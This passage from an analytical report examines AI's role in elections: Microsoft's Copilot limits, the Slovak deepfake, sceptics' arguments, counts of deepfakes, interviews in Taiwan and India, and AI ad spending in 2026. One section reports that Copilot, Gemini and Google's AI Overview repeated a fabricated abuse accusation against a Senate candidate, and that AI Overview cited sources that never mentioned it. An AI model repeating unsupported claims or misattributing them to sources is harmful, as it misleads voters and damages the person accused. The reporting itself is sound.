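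By September 2024, Copilot was sending people who asked for election information to an ordinary search. Badanes said the assistant had done well in tests, but that even one inaccurate or slightly misleading answer in ten would be unacceptable. She did not think the risk was worth taking "just to be able to prove our product can do it". For similar reasons, Microsoft's image generator was supposed to refuse requests for pictures of presidential candidates. She hoped the company could lift these limits in a year or two, once it could vouch for the answers.

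### The 2026 midterms

In Badanes's post on the midterms, published on 15 September 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that AI can struggle with election information, which changes fast and may be disputed, partial or "stripped of essential context". The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* quotes the passage. The new version of "Check. Recheck. Vote.", set out in Microsoft's *AI literacy for voters*, still covers deepfakes but gives more space to checking chatbot answers. Microsoft advises voters to treat an AI answer as a starting point, open its sources and confirm deadlines and polling places with an election office.

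On 20 October, five weeks after her post and the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video showed a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, and falsely accused him of sexual misconduct. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported the next day that the real man whose name the video used said he was not the person in it. More than 850,000 people viewed the clip in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

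Researchers at the network analysis company Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian group that staged the Harris hit-and-run story in 2024. The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI Overview repeated the false claim. The sources that AI Overview cited didn't mention it.

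Chatbots had done much better in other tests that year. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot corrected the false premise. In the Brennan Center's study, all six chatbots refused to endorse familiar claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud.

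The age of the claims probably explains much of the difference. Journalists had already debunked the monastery story and the voting-machine claims, so a chatbot could find the correction. On the first morning of the Talarico video, it could find little reliable material. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, calls this gap a "data void" and wants chatbots to tell users when they have little information. She notes that search engines have struggled with the same problem for years. Sending Copilot's users to an ordinary search, as Microsoft did in 2024, would have let them see how little supported the accusation, though it would not have filled the gap.

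## How did her view compare with others', and what did the elections show?

Some people in Badanes's field were more worried than she was, and some were less. Most observers agreed with her that AI made old kinds of deception easier, but they disagreed, mainly about when it would do the most harm and who would cause it. Far fewer deceptive fakes appeared during the 2024 elections than people had feared, though researchers still disagree about why.

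### Other views before the US vote

The clearest contrast came from Badanes's own company, Microsoft. Two days after she said she was less concerned than before, Brad Smith warned the Senate about the final 48 hours before the election. Both could be right, because the danger could have eased over the year and still peak just before the vote. But Smith was talking about foreign governments, while Badanes was looking back on months of elections that AI had not disrupted.

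Daniel Weiner, who directs the elections programme at the Brennan Center, shared Smith's concern about timing. In Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks*, an NPR report from February 2024, he called AI "more of a threat amplifier" than a threat of its own. He expected it to help people who discourage voters or spread bogus claims, especially just before an election, when journalists and campaigns have little time to check anything. Badanes also saw AI as an amplifier, saying on the *Ideas* podcast that adversaries were using it to build on what they already did. But she talked more about the weeks after a vote than the days before it.

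In the same NPR report, Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute raised a concern about small elections that she later voiced too. He said that the national press would check a fake of a presidential candidate, but that there might be no local journalist left to check one in a mayor's race.

Like Badanes, Renée DiResta feared fabricated evidence of a rigged vote, but she thought people paid too much attention to the idea that one sensational fake could swing an election. She told the Center for Democracy & Technology audience that in 2020 ordinary users passed on rumours, influencers picked them up, and algorithms spread them to a wider, receptive public. In her view, whether people believed a fabricated clip would depend on whom they trusted.

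DiResta expected the most consequential uses of AI to come from real domestic users, because foreign operators still struggled to reach an audience. Badanes, whose company tracks foreign governments, drew more of her examples from Russia and Iran. DiResta welcomed provenance as a first step but did not think technology alone could restore trust.

Roy Austin of Meta largely agreed with Badanes. He said AI had not caused the trouble many people expected, and that Americans had misled one another for political power since the country's founding. He called AI an "accelerant", a word he credited to a Meta executive. Badanes had stressed how often detection falls short, but Austin was more hopeful about using AI as a defence, because Meta has to moderate far more posts than people could review.

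Clint Watts, her colleague at Microsoft, had more confidence in the public. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds". People who have watched a politician for years notice when something is wrong, and they tell one another on social media. Badanes said that nobody can identify AI images by eye. The two views are compatible if crowds rely on what they know about the politician rather than on flaws in the picture. Watts made an exception for people who are alone, which fits Badanes's concern about cloned voices on the phone.

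### The Slovak recording

Smith and Weiner both pointed to Slovakia, which voted on 30 September 2023. The fake vote-buying conversation circulated as a video, with poor-quality sound over still pictures of Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how it spread on 28 September:

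- **After 10 am:** somebody created the video file, according to its metadata.
- **12:05 pm:** Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a hidden account. More than 13,000 people viewed it there.
- **About 3 pm:** Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts, where it drew about 50,000 views.
- **3:45 pm:** fact-checkers at the news agency AFP began to examine it.
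- **About 4 pm:** the police warned the public about AI fakes.
- **Shortly before 10 pm:** AFP published its finding that the conversation was not authentic. Facebook flagged the video the same day.

AFP debunked the fake within seven hours of Marček's post, more than a day before voting began, though people often describe it as having come too late for anyone to check. Getting the correction to voters during the 48-hour silence was harder, and Marček left the video up.

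An AFP fact-checker estimated that the video had more than 100,000 views in total. If every view came from a different person, the viewers would equal roughly 3 per cent of Slovakia's 3.5 million or so Facebook users. The estimate does not include chain emails or private messages.

Progressive Slovakia led the exit polls by several points but lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18 per cent to 23, which increased suspicion that the fake had changed the result. The gap between the exit polls and the result is evidence of a polling error, not of the recording's influence, because exit pollsters question people who have already voted. Any votes the recording had turned against Šimečka would have been reflected in the exit polls too. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

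They also give reasons why Fico might have won anyway. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and many felt a long-standing attachment to Russia or had tired of supporting Ukraine. Progressive Slovakia's vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, doubted that the fake had worked. In a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said his party's analysis suggested that Smer had been better at winning over undecided voters in the last days. His view carries some weight because his party lost and had an obvious motive to blame the fake.

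Others disagree. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said the video "swung" the election. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper on the case, argues that it energised disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative for lack of data. Weiner thought there was a "plausible case" that the fake affected the outcome. De Nadal and Jančárik do not rule out an effect, noting that prominent politicians shared the video and that a population that already expected election fraud was unusually likely to believe it.

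Settling the question would have required a survey of the same voters before and after 28 September, comparing those who heard the recording with those who did not. None of these accounts is based on such a survey. The Slovak case is evidence that a fake can reach many people in the last two days of a campaign, but not that it can decide an election.

### The sceptics' case

The fullest argument that people overestimated the danger is *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. It first argues that changing anyone's vote is hard. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertising in the 2024 US presidential election. Yet when other researchers pooled 40 field experiments on advertising and campaign contact in US general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was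 zero. Another team removed political ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 vote and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

Simon and Altay conclude that AI propaganda meets the same resistance, because most voters have long-standing loyalties, pay little attention to politics and see far more messages than they can absorb. Making more propaganda, or making it more realistic, doesn't change these conditions.

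The comparison is weaker for some kinds of fake. Viewers can discount an advertisement because it is openly meant to win their support. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire gave voters a false reason to stay at home, and the Slovak recording was passed off as evidence of a crime. Experiments with ordinary ads do not test either kind of message.

Simon and Altay attribute the widespread alarm partly to "strong, at times self-serving claims" by industry, academics and experts. Technology companies can attract investors and customers by encouraging, or at least not denying, the belief that their products are extraordinarily powerful. Even a warning that AI might wreck an election supports that belief. Simon and Altay list other causes too, including competition for attention and the sincere concern of people who have seen digital technology damage elections in their own countries.

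The charge applies only partly to Badanes. She worked for a company that sold AI while warning about it, so she had the incentive they describe. But she lowered her estimate of the danger seven weeks before the US vote, when many people were still warning about it. She also spoke frankly about the limits of detectors and of Copilot, which did not make AI sound all-powerful.

A sceptic could reply that a calmer message also suits Microsoft, because it makes AI seem safer. If both alarm and reassurance can serve the company, her employer's interests are weak evidence about whether she was right. She and the sceptics agree on one point. Simon and Altay think alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy, which is close to the warning about overhyping she gave ten months earlier.

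### How many fakes were there?

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They judged that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. These included satire, translated speeches and a candidate with laryngitis who used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

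For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One supposed AI video in the database actually featured a hired actor. They concluded that AI had added little to what a determined forger could already do, and that misinformation succeeds mainly because people want to believe it.

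The $150 that Steve Kramer paid for the Biden recording supports their point about cost, since a human impersonator might have charged about as much. But the price of one fake is a poor guide to the cost of making a thousand versions in ten languages, where AI saves much more. The database also included only cases that somebody had noticed. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, although it started earlier.

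Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, were much more common than AI fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the News Literacy Project, a US educational non-profit, found them seven times as often as AI content in its collection of 2024 election misinformation. Simon and Altay cite the Project's finding that about 6 per cent of its examples involved AI. The two figures are compatible because many false claims are plain text and involve neither kind of fake.

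Simon and Altay gathered similar counts from elsewhere:

| Who counted | What they counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Researchers in Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during major elections | Under 1% |

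Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, but the independent counts are also low. They support Badanes's comment in April 2025 that Russia had little need for new tricks.

### Interviews in Taiwan and India

Madeleine Daepp and Robert Osazuwa Ness, her guests on the *Ideas* podcast, looked for reasons behind the low numbers. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) describes 55 interviews with 72 people. The team spent a month in Taiwan around the January 2024 election, interviewing fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who fight disinformation. In June, just after voting ended in India, it spent three weeks there and also interviewed people who make political content, such as consultants and influencers.

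People who fight disinformation had expected AI to be used mostly for deceptive attacks on candidates, but they saw few. Daepp and colleagues sorted the AI portrayals they found by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and by whether the portrayal promoted or attacked its subject. Hidden attacks, or deepfakes in the strict sense, were a small part of the total.

Indian creators often preferred to make the AI obvious. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said of a picture of a candidate, "We purposefully made it more cartoony." His audience cared about the message and did not mind an unreal picture. An obvious fake also carried less risk of a defamation case or a ruined reputation. Indian fact-checkers noticed that people used one voice-cloning service less after it began charging a dollar a month. Daepp and colleagues attribute the drop to the payment details, which made users identifiable,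 rather than to the price.

Daepp and colleagues disagree here with Kapoor and Narayanan, who stress that forgers struggle to find an audience and that partisans already have all the misinformation they want. Daepp's team found that well-funded campaigns in India could buy an audience by paying influencers and content farms. They think fear of the law and of losing work did more to hold deepfakes back.

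The disagreement affects whether Badanes's warnings should be judged exaggerated. They were if deepfakes were never much use. But if people held back because they feared the consequences, the danger was real and could return when those consequences weaken. Daepp leaned towards the second view when she spoke to Badanes on the podcast. She said that many people had worked hard to prevent a flood of fakes, and she gave some of the credit to training run by Badanes's team. However, Badanes and her colleagues all worked for Microsoft, and Daepp offered no comparison with places that had no such training. Ness was more cautious, saying that a company that has not suffered a terrible hack would be silly to conclude that it never will.

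Daepp and colleagues also implicitly criticise programmes like hers. They argue that the word "deepfake" led people to focus on forged images of candidates and build defences against them. Meanwhile, propagandists were using AI to make AI pasta, tailor videos to a viewer's caste or job, and work in languages they themselves did not speak.

The interviews have limits. Most participants were experts, not ordinary voters. The team interviewed no content creators in Taiwan, so its evidence about what deters creators comes almost entirely from India. People who make deceptive fakes may be reluctant to admit it to Microsoft researchers.

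### What the counts leave out

A low count of deepfakes does not prove that they had little effect. One convincing recording released just before a vote could matter more than a thousand silly pictures, and the most effective fakes may go undetected. In Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, Zeve Sanderson of New York University said that researchers still lacked a rigorous sense of who had used generative AI at scale and for what purposes.

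A high count also does not prove a large effect. The same report quotes Dilip, a trader in Jaipur who enjoyed AI videos mocking the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi but had already decided how to vote. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, did not believe that AI had changed the outcome of the election, but he thought it had influenced people's thinking. He also thought that as misleading material piled up, "people just started to give up" on telling what was true.

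Farid's concern is close to Badanes's fear that people would stop believing anything. Researchers cannot test it by counting fakes, because someone can lose trust after reading about deepfakes without ever seeing one. They would have to survey the same people repeatedly and separate the effect of AI from everything else that has made those people distrust the news. Simon and Altay partly accept this objection. They think the evidence rules out strong effects on elections, but not subtle ones.

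### AI campaign material in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024 American campaigns have used AI much more, mostly to make their own material. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and posts on X from a list of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. They checked the text with a commercial AI detector and the images with an OpenAI model. The tools flagged 7.6 per cent of nearly 30,000 text samples and 6.1 per cent of about 104,000 images. AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures.

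The 6.1 per cent figure for images may be unreliable. The researchers tested the model on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made, and its results differed from the existing labels for more than a fifth. Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the pictures made without AI. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1 per cent of a collection with no AI images. The model presumably did better on campaign images, but many of those it flagged could still be genuine.

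Incumbents scored about 20 per cent lower than challengers on the researchers' combined measure of AI use. Almost no candidates disclosed that they used AI. The researchers found a notice about AI on one website, and no disclosure on any of the 505 X posts with flagged images that they checked by hand. Candidates in states with laws on deceptive AI content did not use measurably less AI overall. Most of those laws cover only deceptive material, so this does not show that candidates broke them.

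Paid advertising grew faster still. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reported at least 164 political ads that AI had generated or enhanced by early September 2026. Six weeks later, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Project's tally had reached 220. More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

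Deck (2026) reported that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the 2026 ads. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only a slight difference between the parties' use of AI in candidates' own websites, emails and posts up to 2025, so the gap may have more to do with who buys AI advertising than with who uses AI.

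These totals don't measure whether the ads deceived or persuaded anyone. They include an ad whether AI invented a speech or only improved the background. In late October, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the electoral effect was "yet to be seen", and the spending figures published after the vote do not measure it. The 850,000 views of the fake accusation against James Talarico do not show how many Texans believed it, or even how many viewers could vote in Texas.

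Comparing the results of campaigns that did and did not use AI would also mislead. Challengers use more AI than incumbents and usually lose, so AI could appear to reduce a candidate's votes even if it had no effect. A better test would be to show randomly chosen voters either an AI-made ad or an ordinary version of the same message, then ask both groups how they planned to vote.
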